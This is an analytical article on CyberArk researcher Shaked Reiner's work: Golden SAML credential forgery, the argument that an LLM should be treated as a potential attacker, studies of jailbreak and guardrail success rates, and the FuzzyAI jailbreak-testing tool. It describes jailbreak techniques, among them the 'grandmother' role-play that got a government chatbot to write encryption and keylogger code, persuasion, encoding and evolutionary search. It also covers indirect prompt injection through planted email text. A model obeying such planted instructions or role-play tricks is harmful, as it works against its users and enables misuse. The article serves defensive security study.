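# Shaked Reiner and CyberArk Labs on jailbreaking language models and securing AI agents

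## Who Shaked Reiner is, and his earlier work on forged identities

Shaked Reiner is a security researcher who argues that attackers will always be able to manipulate large language models, so engineers should build the surrounding software as if the model were working for an attacker. Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are programs that generate text using patterns learned from a very large body of writing. Companies now connect them to email, databases and source code, and Reiner's claim applies when an attacker controls part of what the model reads.

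Reiner made the claim in his 2024 essay *AI Treason*, which he signed as a principal cyber researcher at CyberArk Labs, the research group of the security company CyberArk. He had worked there since at least November 2017, when he published an attack on corporate login systems that was unrelated to AI. His speaker page for the 2021 Hack In The Box (HITB) conference in Amsterdam lists his interests as vulnerability research, operating system security and malware, and his hobby as reverse engineering random pieces of software.

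His documented talks since then are about AI. He presented the webinar *Agents Under Attack* alone, with a live demonstration of attacks on an AI system. On 19 August 2025 he appeared with Nil Ashkenazi, then a software engineering intern at CyberArk, in the company's webinar *Securing the Rise of Agentic AI*. The session was for security managers and also covered the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to outside tools and data. That webinar's page is the latest dated page that gives his title, which was still principal cyber researcher. His position since Palo Alto Networks bought CyberArk in February 2026 is undocumented.

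The record for the RSA Conference of March 2026, a large industry meeting in San Francisco, is also incomplete. The conference listed Ashkenazi as a speaker, now with the title of security researcher. In *RSAC 2026 Kicks Off Today*, the security blogger Juan Carlos Munera (2026) reported that CyberArk's speakers had cancelled three sessions, "Crashing Comets", "Pass-ta-Key" and "Shattering the Enterprise Sandbox", and that he expected recordings to appear later. Munera does not say who was due to present them, and there is no established link between Reiner and any of the three.

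### Jailbreaks, prompt injection and agents

After its initial training, a language model will continue almost any text, including harmful text. Developers therefore train it further to refuse certain requests, such as those for help making a weapon. Many also add a guardrail, which is a filter or policy check outside the model that screens its inputs or outputs. Either safeguard can work when the other fails. A request may get past the filter and still be refused by the model, or the model may comply and the filter may block its answer.

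A jailbreak is an input that makes a language model produce output that its developer trained or configured it to refuse. Researchers usually measure a jailbreaking method by its attack success rate, the share of test requests for which it obtained the forbidden output, as scored by a stated judge (a person or, often, another model). Reiner uses the word "jailbreak" more broadly, for any manipulation that makes a model behave in an unintended or harmful way. This includes a related kind of attack that is worth distinguishing because it can have a different victim.

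Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is direct when the attacker types it and indirect when it sits in data that the model reads. Suppose a manager uses an AI assistant to summarise her email, and an outsider sends her a message that contains, among ordinary sentences, an instruction to the assistant. When she asks for the day's summary, the model reads that message with the rest and may follow the instruction, even though the outsider never logged in to anything and the manager did nothing wrong.

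The weakness arises because the developer's standing instructions (the "system prompt"), the user's request and the outsider's email all reach the model as one run of text, and it has no dependable way to tell which parts carry authority. Reiner (2025), in *Agents Under Attack*, therefore treats everything that enters the model's input as a possible way in for an attacker. He also thinks the two forms of injection call for different skills. Someone attacking a chatbot directly tends to disguise a request that the model would otherwise refuse. An indirect attack needs no such disguise, but the planted text has to draw the model away from its task and make it put the attacker's instruction first.

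How much harm follows depends on what the model can do. A chatbot that only answers questions can give a bad answer. Reiner defines an AI agent as a system in which a language model's output decides what the program does next and can trigger real actions through tools. A tool is a small piece of code, such as one that sends a message or queries a database, which the model triggers by writing text in a fixed format. Reiner notes that some agents also have a memory that lasts from one run to the next. Planted text that gets into this memory can keep affecting the agent after the original message is gone.

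Least privilege, one of the oldest remedies in computer security, means giving a user or program only the access its task requires, and it applies to agents with little change. The manager's assistant needs to read email, but not to send or delete it. If it can't do either, a successful injection can still corrupt the summary, which may be harmful in itself, but it can't empty the mailbox or write to her clients in her name.

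### Golden SAML

Reiner's 2017 work also dealt with what happens when an attacker gains control of something that other systems rely on, in that case the part of a company's network that confirms people's identities.

Most large organisations use single sign-on, which lets an employee log in once and then open many services without entering another password. A central system called the identity provider handles the login. A common one is Microsoft's Active Directory Federation Services (AD FS), which a company can run on its own servers. The services that rely on it may belong to other firms, such as Amazon's cloud platform. Security Assertion Markup Language (SAML) is an open standard for the messages between the identity provider and these services.

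In a typical login, an employee opens a service, which sends her browser to the identity provider. The provider checks her password and perhaps a second factor, such as a code on her phone. It then writes a short statement with her user name, her permissions and how long the statement is valid, signs it with a private cryptographic key, and sends it to the service through her browser. The service checks the signature against the provider's public certificate and lets her in.

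The service never sees her password. It relies only on the signature, which proves that whoever wrote the statement held the private key, so an intruder who steals the key can write such statements himself. In *Golden SAML*, Reiner (2017) showed that the forger controls every field, so he can appear as any user, with any permissions, and at some services even as a user who does not exist. The name alludes to the "golden ticket", an older attack by Benjamin Delpy on Kerberos, the login protocol of Windows networks. The security writer Roger Grimes had described the golden ticket in 2014 as forging the whole office that issues tickets, and Reiner interpreted his own attack the same way, as in effect setting up a second identity provider that no service can tell from the real one.

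Neither a second factor nor a change of the victim's password stops the attack, because the identity provider checks both at a step the forger skips. The forger can work from almost any computer, inside or outside the company's network. The signing key did not renew automatically, so a stolen one could stay useful for a long time. Reiner found one obstacle when he tested the attack against Amazon's cloud, which rejected any statement more than five minutes old, whatever validity period the forger had written into it. This is only a small hindrance, because the forger can produce a new statement at any time. Along with the post, CyberArk released a program called shimit that carries out the attack. It let other people check the result, but it also meant that intruders had less work to do to carry out the attack themselves.

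Microsoft did not class any of this as a vulnerability. In Threatpost's *SAML Post-Intrusion Attack Mirrors 'Golden Ticket'*, Reiner's colleague Doron Naim relayed the company's reasoning that the attacker must already have broken into the network and hold domain administrator access, the highest level of control over a Windows network. The first condition is hard to dispute, and Reiner did not dispute it, but the second is stricter than his own account, in which control of the AD FS account is enough to get the key. He called Golden SAML "not a vulnerability per se", since SAML, AD FS and Amazon's cloud all work as designed and there is no faulty code to fix.

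He disagreed about what follows, pointing out that software makers had dismissed golden tickets on the same grounds and that intruders went on using them to stay hidden in networks for years. Golden SAML also extends an intruder's reach from the company's own machines to every outside service that accepts the company's logins. So he advised defenders to "assume breach", meaning to design a system as if an attacker already controls one of its parts. In practice this meant watching the AD FS account closely and replacing the signing key periodically. He used the same phrase about language models seven years later, and the reasoning carries over fairly well, because a designer who cannot remove a weakness can still limit how much depends on the weak part.

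Real intruders used forged statements within about three years. In the SolarWinds compromise, which came to light in December 2020, attackers hid malicious code in updates to a widely used network management product and so got into many of its customers' networks, including those of US government agencies. MITRE, an American non-profit, keeps a public catalogue of attackers' methods called ATT&CK. Its entry *Forge Web Credentials*, dated 17 December 2020, records that the group known as APT29 created login tokens with compromised SAML signing certificates during the SolarWinds operation. The entry describes the technique Reiner published but does not use his name for it. This is good evidence that the threat was real and that capable attackers considered the technique worth using, though it does not show that they learned it from CyberArk.

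In 2017 Reiner warned that a well-executed forgery would be extremely difficult to detect. The MITRE ATT&CK entry improves on that advice by suggesting that defenders look for successful logins with a valid signature where the identity provider has no record of the person logging in beforehand. To shut out a forger, administrators should replace the signing certificate twice in quick succession, which invalidates tokens made with the old one. The entry also describes how an intruder with enough permissions can forge tokens without stealing a key, by registering his own identity provider as a trusted one and signing with its key.

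### CyberArk's business and the authorship of its research

CyberArk became known for privileged access management, which controls the accounts that can change or read an organisation's most sensitive systems. Its products cover people as well as machine identities, the accounts and credentials that programs use to access other systems. Palo Alto Networks, a larger American security company, acquired it in February 2026, according to The Enterprise AI Show's *Agents Are Identities Too*, a podcast episode that Palo Alto Networks sponsored. Forrester's *RSAC 2026* (2026) gives the price as $25 billion. Later that year Palo Alto Networks launched Idira, a platform for managing the identities of people, machines and AI agents. Ynet News' *Palo Alto Networks launches Idira to secure AI and enterprise identities* reported that existing CyberArk customers get some of the upgrades automatically but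 may need extra licences to protect machine and AI identities.

The company therefore earns money when organisations worry about stolen credentials and programs with too much power, both subjects Reiner writes about. *Golden SAML* closes by recommending a CyberArk product, Endpoint Privilege Manager. *Agents Under Attack* came out on 9 April 2025, and the next day CyberArk (2025) announced a product for securing AI agents, citing a forecast from the consultancy Gartner that a quarter of corporate breaches in 2028 would trace back to the abuse of agents. One defence in Reiner's post is zero standing privilege, which means granting access only for the duration of a task, so that there are no permanent rights to steal. On The Enterprise AI Show, Amy Blackshaw, who runs identity marketing at Palo Alto Networks, also recommended it for agents.

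This commercial interest does not make the technical findings doubtful. Anyone with a test network could run shimit and see whether it worked, and MITRE, which has no such product to sell, also recommends restricting access to the AD FS server and granting administrator rights only for as long as a task takes. Readers have more reason to want a second opinion on questions that a demonstration cannot settle, such as how common these attacks will be and whether a company would do better to buy access controls or to give the model less to do in the first place.

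All of CyberArk Labs' work comes from the same interest, but different people wrote it. Two of Reiner's colleagues, Eran Shimony and Shai Dvash, wrote the main post on FuzzyAI, a tool for testing models against jailbreaks, and "Operation Grandma", which is about attacks on chatbots.

| Work | Subject | Signed by |
|---|---|---|
| *Golden SAML* | Forged logins to cloud services | Reiner |
| *AI Treason* | The language model as a potential attacker | Reiner |
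| *Agents Under Attack* | Attacks on an AI agent that reviews code | Reiner |
| Main FuzzyAI post | A tool for testing models | Shimony and Dvash |
| "Operation Grandma" | Jailbreaks of chatbots | Shimony and Dvash |

Even the three posts Reiner signed are partly group work. He writes "we" throughout, credits the discovery of Golden SAML to CyberArk Labs as a whole, and in *AI Treason* draws on the company's experience of building language models into its products.

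## Reiner's argument that a language model should be treated as an attacker

Reiner published the short essay *AI Treason* on CyberArk's blog on 2 August 2024. He argues that attackers will always be able to jailbreak a language model "in the current state of LLMs", and that the damage they can then do depends on what the model can reach. He concludes that engineers should apply the "assume breach" principle to the model, as he had recommended for login servers in 2017, and build protections around the model.

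Reiner's "always" applies only to the models of 2024, because he qualifies it by referring to the current state of LLMs. He omits that limit in his closing slogan, "LLM == attacker". The argument supports only the claim in his opening summary, that the model is a potential attacker.

His conclusion also holds without the word "always", as long as a designer cannot predict which inputs will make the model fail and a failure would do serious damage. Those conditions are a reason to build protections even around a model that resists nearly every attack. How often the model fails then matters mostly for deciding how much to spend on the protections.

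### What the model can reach

To show how much the harm varies, Reiner starts with what the programmer Simon Willison calls a "screenshot attack", which makes a chatbot produce something it shouldn't, such as instructions for a crime. The attacker can publish the answer to embarrass the developer, or use the information, which Reiner says is on the internet anyway. The same manipulation is much more serious if the model can query a database, call outside services or access other machines on the network, because the attacker can then use the model as a base for further attacks.

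In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison uses "jailbreaking" for tricking a model into doing something embarrassing, and treats prompt injection, a term he coined, as a separate problem. Reiner uses "jailbreak" for both, which leaves a gap in his argument. Developers train models to refuse to explain bomb-making, but sending an email is a normal task for an assistant, so a study of how often models give out forbidden information does not measure how often they obey instructions planted in a message.

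Reiner (2024), in *Anatomy of an LLM RCE*, gave an example of his own that October. RCE stands for remote code execution, which means running commands of one's choice on somebody else's computer. LoLLMs, an open-source program that connects users to various language models, gave the model a calculator, a small piece of code that was supposed to accept only arithmetic. Reiner found a way to make the calculator run any command on the server, but he still had to get the model, one of OpenAI's GPT-4 family, to pass his input to it. The model's training only delayed him, because a more innocent-looking request worked after two attempts failed. A calculator that really accepted only arithmetic would have stopped him. The LoLLMs developers have since fixed the flaw.

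His view that text alone does little harm is harder to defend now. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) worry in *Constitutional Classifiers* that a model's answers could help people without scientific training make chemical or biological weapons. Such people can't check scientific claims, so they would need reliable and specific answers to a long series of questions, which a jailbroken model might supply. If they are right, a chatbot with no tools can still do serious damage, and restricting its access to other systems does not prevent it.

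### The evidence behind "always"

Reiner first cites a study from Peking University, *LLM Lies* (Yao, Ning and colleagues, 2023). He writes that five characters were enough to make the model Vicuna say that Donald Trump won the 2020 election. The paper does include such an example, in which two short fragments, five letters in all, replace parts of the original question. Yao, Ning and colleagues tested two small open models, Vicuna-7B and LLaMA2-7B-chat, by trying to get a particular false answer to simple factual questions. Lightly altered questions worked in 92% of cases on Vicuna and 54% on LLaMA2, and strings of nonsense worked in 81% and 31%. All these percentages are multiples of 1/26, so the test probably used only 26 questions. The models were also getting ordinary facts wrong, which is different from producing something their developers had trained them to refuse.

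Yao and colleagues also offer a proof, the only part of Reiner's evidence that might support "always" as a general claim. A language model converts each word or word fragment into a list of numbers, called a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of attention blocks. At each position, a block transforms the vectors and outputs their weighted average, with weights that add up to 1. If an attacker could replace every input vector with the same vector *e*, the average would be the transformed *e* regardless of the weights, so the attacker could choose the output by choosing *e*.

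The algebra is correct, but it covers only a single block and assumes the attacker can choose any numbers. A real attacker has to type text from a fixed vocabulary, and many attempts failed in the tests that used text. The researchers also tried a simple defence, making the model decline to answer whenever it was unusually uncertain about its first word. It then rejected 46% of the nonsense strings and 62% of the altered questions, and still answered every normal question.

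The study from EPFL, the technical university in Lausanne, is much closer to Reiner's claim. In *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024) tested 50 harmful requests and report a 100% attack success rate on every leading model they list, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. An attack counted as successful only if GPT-4 scored the answer ten out of ten. The researchers also inspected the answers and found a significant number of false positives for one model, Claude 2.1. Earlier attacks had reached 38% on the largest Llama 2 model, though on different requests, so that model had looked fairly robust until somebody designed an attack for it.

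The 100% is the share of requests for which the attack eventually worked, not the chance that a single attempt works. On some models, the attack could involve up to 10,000 automated trials for one request. Andriushchenko and colleagues also had to adapt it to each model, and some versions relied on features of the developers' interfaces that a company can withdraw. They mention that a change by OpenAI had already disabled two earlier attacks by other researchers. The study therefore shows that the leading models of 2024 failed against determined attackers, but it cannot show that later models will. The same limit applies to CyberArk's later claim that its FuzzyAI tool had jailbroken every major model tested.

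On damage, Reiner writes that researchers at Black Hat Asia, a security conference, found remote code execution vulnerabilities caused by language models in 31% of "the targeted code bases". In *LLM4Shell*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2024) tested 51 applications and could run their own commands on the server in 16 of them, or 31%. Of those 16, 14 let them open a remote command line, and four of the 14 also let them get full administrator rights. One other application was open to an attack on its database.

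For *Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps*, Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023) first searched for programming frameworks that run model-written code without adequate checks, then collected the 51 applications because they seemed likely to be affected. About a third were vulnerable. Because of this selection, the share among all applications that use language models is almost certainly lower, and the study does not estimate it. The results support Reiner's advice, because the faults were in ordinary software that ran whatever the model wrote. The researchers found 20 vulnerabilities in 11 frameworks, and engineers can repair faults like these without having to make any model harder to jailbreak.

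### Why a low failure rate is not a security boundary

Suppose a developer improves a model until 99% of attacks on it fail. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 1%, an attacker who tries 100 times has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, and one who tries 300 times has about a 95% chance. If the developer reduces *p* to 0.1%, the attacker needs about 1,000 attempts to get back to 63%, and a program can easily make that many.

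Repeated attempts do not weaken an ordinary access control in this way. If a database account has no permission to delete records, its thousandth request to delete one fails for the same reason as the first, unless the database software has a fault.

Real attempts are not independent, however. The 1% could be an average over a hundred harmful requests, one of which always works while the other 99 never do. An attacker who needs one of the 99 will then fail no matter how often he repeats it. But attackers also learn from their failures, which can raise their chances on later attempts.

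Providers can also limit how fast an account sends requests, or ban it. If a provider bans every account after ten attempts, an attacker with a 1% chance per attempt has just under a 10% chance of succeeding with each account, and has to open a new one for every ten attempts. These measures help much less against indirect prompt injection, because someone who emails the same planted text to a thousand companies has made a thousand attempts without holding an account at any of them.

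### How hard guardrails are to break now

The best evidence for Reiner's premise since he wrote comes from *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, including researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection and got past all of them, mostly with success rates above 90%, although most designers had reported rates near zero. Designers usually test against a fixed list of known attacks, while Nasr and colleagues adapted theirs to each defence. This raised the attack success rate against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, from 2% to 96%. Three of the four filters tested failed against more than 90% of attacks, and the fourth failed against 71%. In a contest with over 500 participants, people succeeded in every scenario.

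This shows that attackers can break these defences, but gives little indication of how much effort they need. Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with a lot of computing power and state that they did not aim to study how hard any particular defence is to break. When they attacked the filters, their program could also see each filter's confidence score, which an outsider often can't. They still consider filters a useful but limited part of a defence, because filters block some unsophisticated attacks.

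Anthropic has measured more directly how hard it is to get past guardrails that it calls Constitutional Classifiers. These are separate models that check the main model's inputs and outputs for material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on nearly all questions in a field. In more than 3,000 hours of work, nobody got answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give.

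That prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical. A later version raised the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. In automated tests, it stopped over 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model without filters.

A year later, another Anthropic team did find universal jailbreaks against this type of filter. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues then tested improved designs in the same way, with eight questions, in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026). In the table, a serious break is an attack that got the model to answer more than five of the eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model, and a universal jailbreak is one that got it to answer all eight.

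| Design | Queries by testers | Serious breaks | Universal jailbreaks | Time to find a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for input and output | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 27 hours on average |
| One filter that reads question and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 100 hours |
| Cheaper two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | None in the bounty programme | – |

Experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version, but needed substantial effort and automated tools. Cunningham and colleagues then added another kind of detector to build the final system. Testers spent over 1,700 hours on it without finding a universal jailbreak, and it flagged only 0.05% of real traffic.

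The newer designs failed about once in 113,000 queries, compared with once in 53,000 for the older one. A patient attacker may still succeed, but he needs days of skilled work, which gives the provider time to notice him. A successful attack can also make the model less capable. Two attacks of the kind that got past the older filters lowered Claude Opus 4's score on a test of difficult science questions from 74% to 32% in one case and 49% in the other. But an attacker has to discover a universal jailbreak only once, since it keeps working until the provider blocks it and he can share it with others.

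Anthropic was testing its own product here, and only on weapons. Such a filter would not catch an injected instruction to forward somebody's email. The evidence that guardrails can be hard to break therefore comes from text-only misuse, which worried Reiner least. He worried most about connected systems, and the results of Nasr and colleagues support his argument there.

In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development (Eadicicco, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, 2026). The company also delayed its next model by six weeks, and Amodei may extend the delay if he is not satisfied with progress by January (Johnson, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*,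 2026).

Anthropic may want stronger safeguards simply because its models have become more dangerous, so the pause doesn't show how often jailbreaks succeed. A failure rate that is tolerable for one model may be intolerable for a more capable one. In the same essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues that the right choices by developers and governments can make the risks very small, which sounds more hopeful than Reiner's view. The two views are compatible because Amodei is responsible for the model, while Reiner is advising people who build software around a model they usually can't change.

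### The six design rules

Reiner offers six rules for limiting what an attacker gains by manipulating a model. The most general is never to use a language model as a security boundary. Suppose a shop's system prompt tells its chatbot to show customers only their own orders. A customer who manipulates the chatbot might be able to read everyone's orders. If the shop's database enforces the restriction instead, manipulating the chatbot won't give the customer access to other people's orders. This requires programming work, and someone has to decide exactly who may see what, a decision the company can put off if it relies on a vague instruction in English.

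Least privilege limits the damage from a successful attack to what an attacker can do with the access the task required. But it makes the assistant less useful, and administrators have to revise its permissions whenever its job changes.

Reiner also wants the model to impersonate the end user, so that it works with only that person's permissions. An employee then can't get at the salary files by asking an assistant with wider access than their own. The rule does little to protect the user, though, because an outsider who takes over the assistant through an email can reach whatever the user can. The user's permissions may also be much wider than the task needs, so designers have to combine this rule with least privilege.

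Another rule is to sanitise the model's output, which means checking or cleaning it before any other program uses it. Reiner's example is cross-site scripting, in which code hidden in a web page's text runs in the visitor's browser. Stripping out such code prevents the attack but also removes some legitimate formatting. This kind of cleaning can't filter out false statements, or harmful commands in the correct format.

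If the model has to run code, Reiner says the code should run in a sandbox, an environment cut off from the rest of the system. Liu and colleagues object that traditional sandboxes are too bulky for light applications and that strict limits can break features. Weak limits fail, as Reiner's own attack on the LoLLMs calculator showed. In their conference talk, Liu and colleagues suggested isolating the individual process, or running the code on a separate cloud service or the user's own device.

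The remaining rule is to sanitise training data, because a model can't leak a record it never learned. For a company that trains its own model, this takes labour and may remove useful data. The rule does little for a company that uses someone else's model, and it doesn't protect the documents a model reads while it works.

None of the six rules covers detecting an attack or recovering from one. This gap is surprising in advice based on "assume breach", since monitoring was a main part of what Reiner recommended under that name in 2017.

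In *Catching the enemy within AI*, written for the British security site teiss, Reiner restates the argument in terms of identity. He repeats the EPFL result and the 31% figure and keeps most of the rules, but replaces impersonation with the advice to approach the model "as you would any employee or end user". The comparison is practical because companies already have procedures for opening, restricting and closing people's accounts. It can also mislead, since employers give staff access partly because they trust their judgement and can hold them responsible. The same planted text may also work on every copy of a model, whereas a trick that fools one clerk will not necessarily fool the next. Permissions that are reasonable for a clerk can therefore be too generous for a model doing the same job.

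## FuzzyAI and the chatbot tests by Reiner's colleagues

Two months before Reiner published *AI Treason*, Shimony and Dvash (2024) described in *Operation Grandma* how they got a chatbot on the website of Israel's Ministry of Labor to misbehave. The chatbot answers questions about workers' rights, such as whether an employer may dismiss people who have to report for reserve duty. Shimony and Dvash could not tell which language model it uses.

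When they asked the chatbot directly how to encrypt files, as ransomware does, it replied that the service was only available at certain hours. They then drew it into a word game and asked it to repeat its input. It returned passages of law and the location of a PDF file on a Windows computer. Because the same text came back several times, they suspected that the software was passing that text to the model as fixed reference material.

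Finally, they asked the chatbot to play their grandmother, a trick they had seen on the social network Mastodon. In that role, it wrote a simple program for encrypting files and another for recording keystrokes. They said the code for both was poor.

This was only a screenshot attack and did little damage, since the laws are public and anyone who can program can write a script that encrypts files.

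In *Israeli researchers convinced government AI*, Shahaf makes the test sound more alarming, writing that the ministry's chatbot also explained how to build a bomb. Shimony and Dvash published no such answer from the chatbot, though they write that chatbots would help with weapon design. Shahaf adds that the grandmother trick no longer works on the ministry's chatbot or most commercial ones.

The grandmother prompt worked widely at the time. Shimony and Dvash strengthened it with emotional persuasion and report that this version worked on ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Gemini, Llama 3 and Mixtral, but not on Claude. CyberArk's researchers told Shahaf that a mother worked as well as a grandmother but other relatives did not, and that nobody could say for certain why any of it worked. Shimony and Dvash's explanation is that models learn human habits of persuasion from their training text. That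 may be right, but it does not explain why the choice of relative matters.

They make general recommendations for more research into making models secure and for continuous testing by people who try to break them, but they don't suggest what the ministry should change. Of these recommendations, CyberArk acted on the one for continuous testing, with a tool called FuzzyAI.

### From fuzzing programs to fuzzing models

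Fuzzing is an old way of testing ordinary software. CERT Polska's *Autonomous fuzzing process under LLM supervision* (2026) defines it as feeding a program random or deliberately malformed input to find bugs. According to *Cloud Penetration Testing* (2013), the word "fuzzer" goes back to Barton Miller of the University of Wisconsin-Madison, who tested Unix programs this way with his students.

To test a photo viewer, for example, a fuzzer might take a valid image file, change a few bytes, open it in the viewer and repeat this many thousands of times. If the viewer crashes, the programmer has the exact file that caused it. Many fuzzers also track which parts of the program each input reaches. As *CyMed* (2023) explains, they usually keep the inputs that reach new parts, since those are more likely to lead to an undiscovered fault.

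A language model doesn't crash when it produces a harmful answer, and it runs much the same code whatever the question, so a tester can't rely on either of these signals. FuzzyAI therefore needs a judge to decide whether an attack has worked.

*Jailbreaking Every LLM With One Simple Click* (Shimony and Dvash, 2025) describes how FuzzyAI tests a model. The user enters a request that the model should refuse and chooses an attack method, which rewrites the request, sometimes with the help of a second model. FuzzyAI sends the rewritten request to the target model, and a classifier, which may be a language model, labels the reply as harmful or harmless. The program reports the rewritten request, the reply and the label, and can save them in a database. A developer can also run a file of requests automatically whenever the product changes.

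The target can be a commercial model, a model on the user's own computer or a company's finished application. Testing the finished application tells a company most, because it includes the system prompt and any guardrails. The attack methods fall into a few families:

| Family | Principle |
|---|---|
| Persuasion | Add emotional appeals or a respectable purpose, such as historical research |
| Role-play | Give the model a character who supposedly need not refuse |
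| Encoding | Disguise the revealing words so that safeguards miss them but the model still understands |
| Long context | Put many invented examples of compliance before the request |
| Repeated sampling | Try many small variations until one works |
| Evolutionary search | Alter the requests, keep the most promising and alter those again |

Only some of FuzzyAI's methods discover new jailbreaks that fixed test suites miss, which is what the reviewer Cankurt praises the tool for in *FuzzyAI*. CyberArk's public project page, *FuzzyAI Fuzzer* (2024), lists 18 methods. One sends the request unchanged, for comparison. Thirteen of the others come from outside publications, and many rewrite every request in the same way, whatever the model replies.

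FuzzyAI is therefore largely a collection of known attacks. Nasr and colleagues showed that results from such a collection can be misleading by breaking defences that had done well against fixed lists of attacks. If a company runs FuzzyAI and finds nothing, it knows that its product resists these attacks, which is useful but is weak evidence that the product would resist a new one.

The tool also handles only text. One of the published attacks it borrows combines text with images, and CyberArk built only the text part. FuzzyAI does not measure what an attacker could do after a successful jailbreak. It might show that a customer service assistant can be talked into swearing, but not that the assistant has permission to delete the customer database, which by Reiner's argument is more important to know.

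### Contributors and upkeep

Shimony said in CyberArk's podcast episode *AI Gone Rogue* (2025) that the project began in early 2024 with some funding from the Israel Innovation Authority, a government agency. CyberArk released the program on 11 December 2024 under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute it. Besides the two authors, the main post credits Nil Ashkenazi, Niv Rabin and Mark Cherp.

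No source shows that Reiner contributed. CyberArk names several contributors in the post and the podcast, and he isn't among them. He could still have helped informally.

He did study jailbreaks with Cherp, who leads CyberArk's vulnerability research team. SC Media's *RSAC 2025* (2025) reports on a talk the two gave in San Francisco in April 2025 about what happens inside a model during an attack. They worked with open models such as Llama 3, whose internal calculations anyone can inspect. Such models process text in a series of layers, and the researchers switched off one layer at a time to see which ones a model needed in order to refuse. They also measured how strongly each layer pushed the model towards words of refusal, and compared its activity during successful and failed attacks.

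Such findings could help attackers design inputs that avoid the protective layers and help developers decide which layers need more training. Reiner's advice to companies did not depend on either use and was much the same as in *AI Treason*.

FuzzyAI's last update with a known date was on 30 November 2025, according to CyberArk's list of its public projects. By July 2026 about 1,500 users of the code-sharing site GitHub had bookmarked it, but CyberArk's *FuzzyAI Fuzzer* page still listed Claude 3.5, GPT-4o, o3 and Gemini 1.5 as the newest supported models from the three best-known developers. CyberArk does not seem to be keeping the program up to date, but it isn't necessarily obsolete, because users can connect newer models themselves.

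### What "jailbroken every major tested AI model" means

CyberArk (2024) launched FuzzyAI with the claim that it had "jailbroken every major tested AI model". The company did not say which models it had tested, with which requests, or how often the attacks succeeded. The podcast's host mentioned 20 models, and Shimony didn't correct him. Shimony said the team had broken each model "at least at some point in time", but that this did not mean all of them were still easy to exploit.

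The main post of April 2025 contains demonstrations but no success rates. Shimony and Dvash show FuzzyAI getting forbidden answers from a small Llama model, GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. For Claude 3.7, they finished the attack manually by pasting a similar request into Claude's ordinary chat window.

One successful jailbreak proves that a model can fail. It doesn't show how many attempts the attacker needed, or whether the same method would work on another request. It also can't be used to rank models, because a model that fails on every second attempt and one that fails once in 100,000 have both been "jailbroken". The claim that models can be jailbroken would therefore remain true even if they became far safer.

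A success rate is more informative. OpenAI tested its o3 model against two sets of known jailbreaks, and the *o3 and o4 mini system card* reports that 100% of replies were safe on one set, after rounding, and 97% on the other. These results are compatible with CyberArk's claim, because an attacker needs only one method from the remaining 3%. OpenAI's figures, too, cover only known attacks.

CyberArk's two best-known announcements of 2025 were also about single successes. OpenAI (2025) released o3-mini on 31 January and said that training it to reason about safety rules had brought it level with the best models at resisting known jailbreaks. Nelson reports in *Researcher Outsmarts, Jailbreaks OpenAI's New o3-mini* that within a week of the release, Shimony posed as a historian and got the model to explain how to inject code into a Windows process that manages passwords. OpenAI conceded that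 this might be a jailbreak, but pointed out that the answer was only an outline of a program, wasn't new and resembled information already on the web.

Shimony himself told Nelson that most of the classic attacks no longer worked on the new model. He also said that each family of models had its own weakness. OpenAI's models were vulnerable to social manipulation and Meta's Llama to disguised words, while Claude too readily wrote code without checking its purpose. These differences are more useful than the headline to a company choosing a model, but he gave no figures to support them.

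On 26 February Shimony announced that he had jailbroken Claude 3.7 in less time than Claude 3.5. Channel Insider's *CyberArk Jailbreaks Claude 3.7, Shows AI Security Challenge* (2025) repeated the comparison but gave no time for either attempt. The newer model may well have been easier to jailbreak, but Shimony would probably have been faster anyway because he had practised on Claude 3.5.

Both results are now dated. No FuzzyAI results are known for models released in 2026, and the evidence on how hard current guardrails are to break comes from other researchers.

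### How a judge's mistakes distort the count

Anyone who runs FuzzyAI on a large scale depends on a classifier to detect jailbreaks, and CyberArk has published no error rates for the classifiers it supplies. Suppose a tester collects 1,000 replies, of which 20 are real jailbreaks. A classifier that catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the other 980 replies would report 67 jailbreaks, of which 18 are real and 49 are false alarms.

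The tester would conclude that the model fails 6.7% of the time, when the true figure is 2%. The same judge would do quite well on a weaker model. If 200 of the 1,000 replies were real failures, the judge would report 220, including 180 real ones. False alarms make up a larger share of the reported failures as a model becomes safer.

A tester who knows the judge's error rates can correct the reported rate by subtracting the false-alarm rate, then dividing by the difference between the catch rate and the false-alarm rate. Here that gives (6.7% − 5%) ÷ (90% − 5%), or 2%. But a small error in the false-alarm rate can change the result considerably. If the tester used 4% instead of 5%, the result would be 3.1%. To estimate the error rates, somebody has to read a sample of replies, including some that the judge passed as harmless.

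Claims of a single success are even more vulnerable to this error. A judge with a 5% false-alarm rate will flag about five of 100 replies even if the model refused every time. Before announcing that a model has failed, someone should read the flagged reply to check that it is accurate enough to help a criminal, since a reply can sound dangerous but be useless.

When a developer runs thousands of tests and then looks at the total, the choice of classifier can matter more than the choice of attack. Shimony and Dvash say in their demonstration of the tool that the choice of classifier "is not critical", which is reasonable when someone will read the single reply themselves.

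### Whether to publish an attack tool

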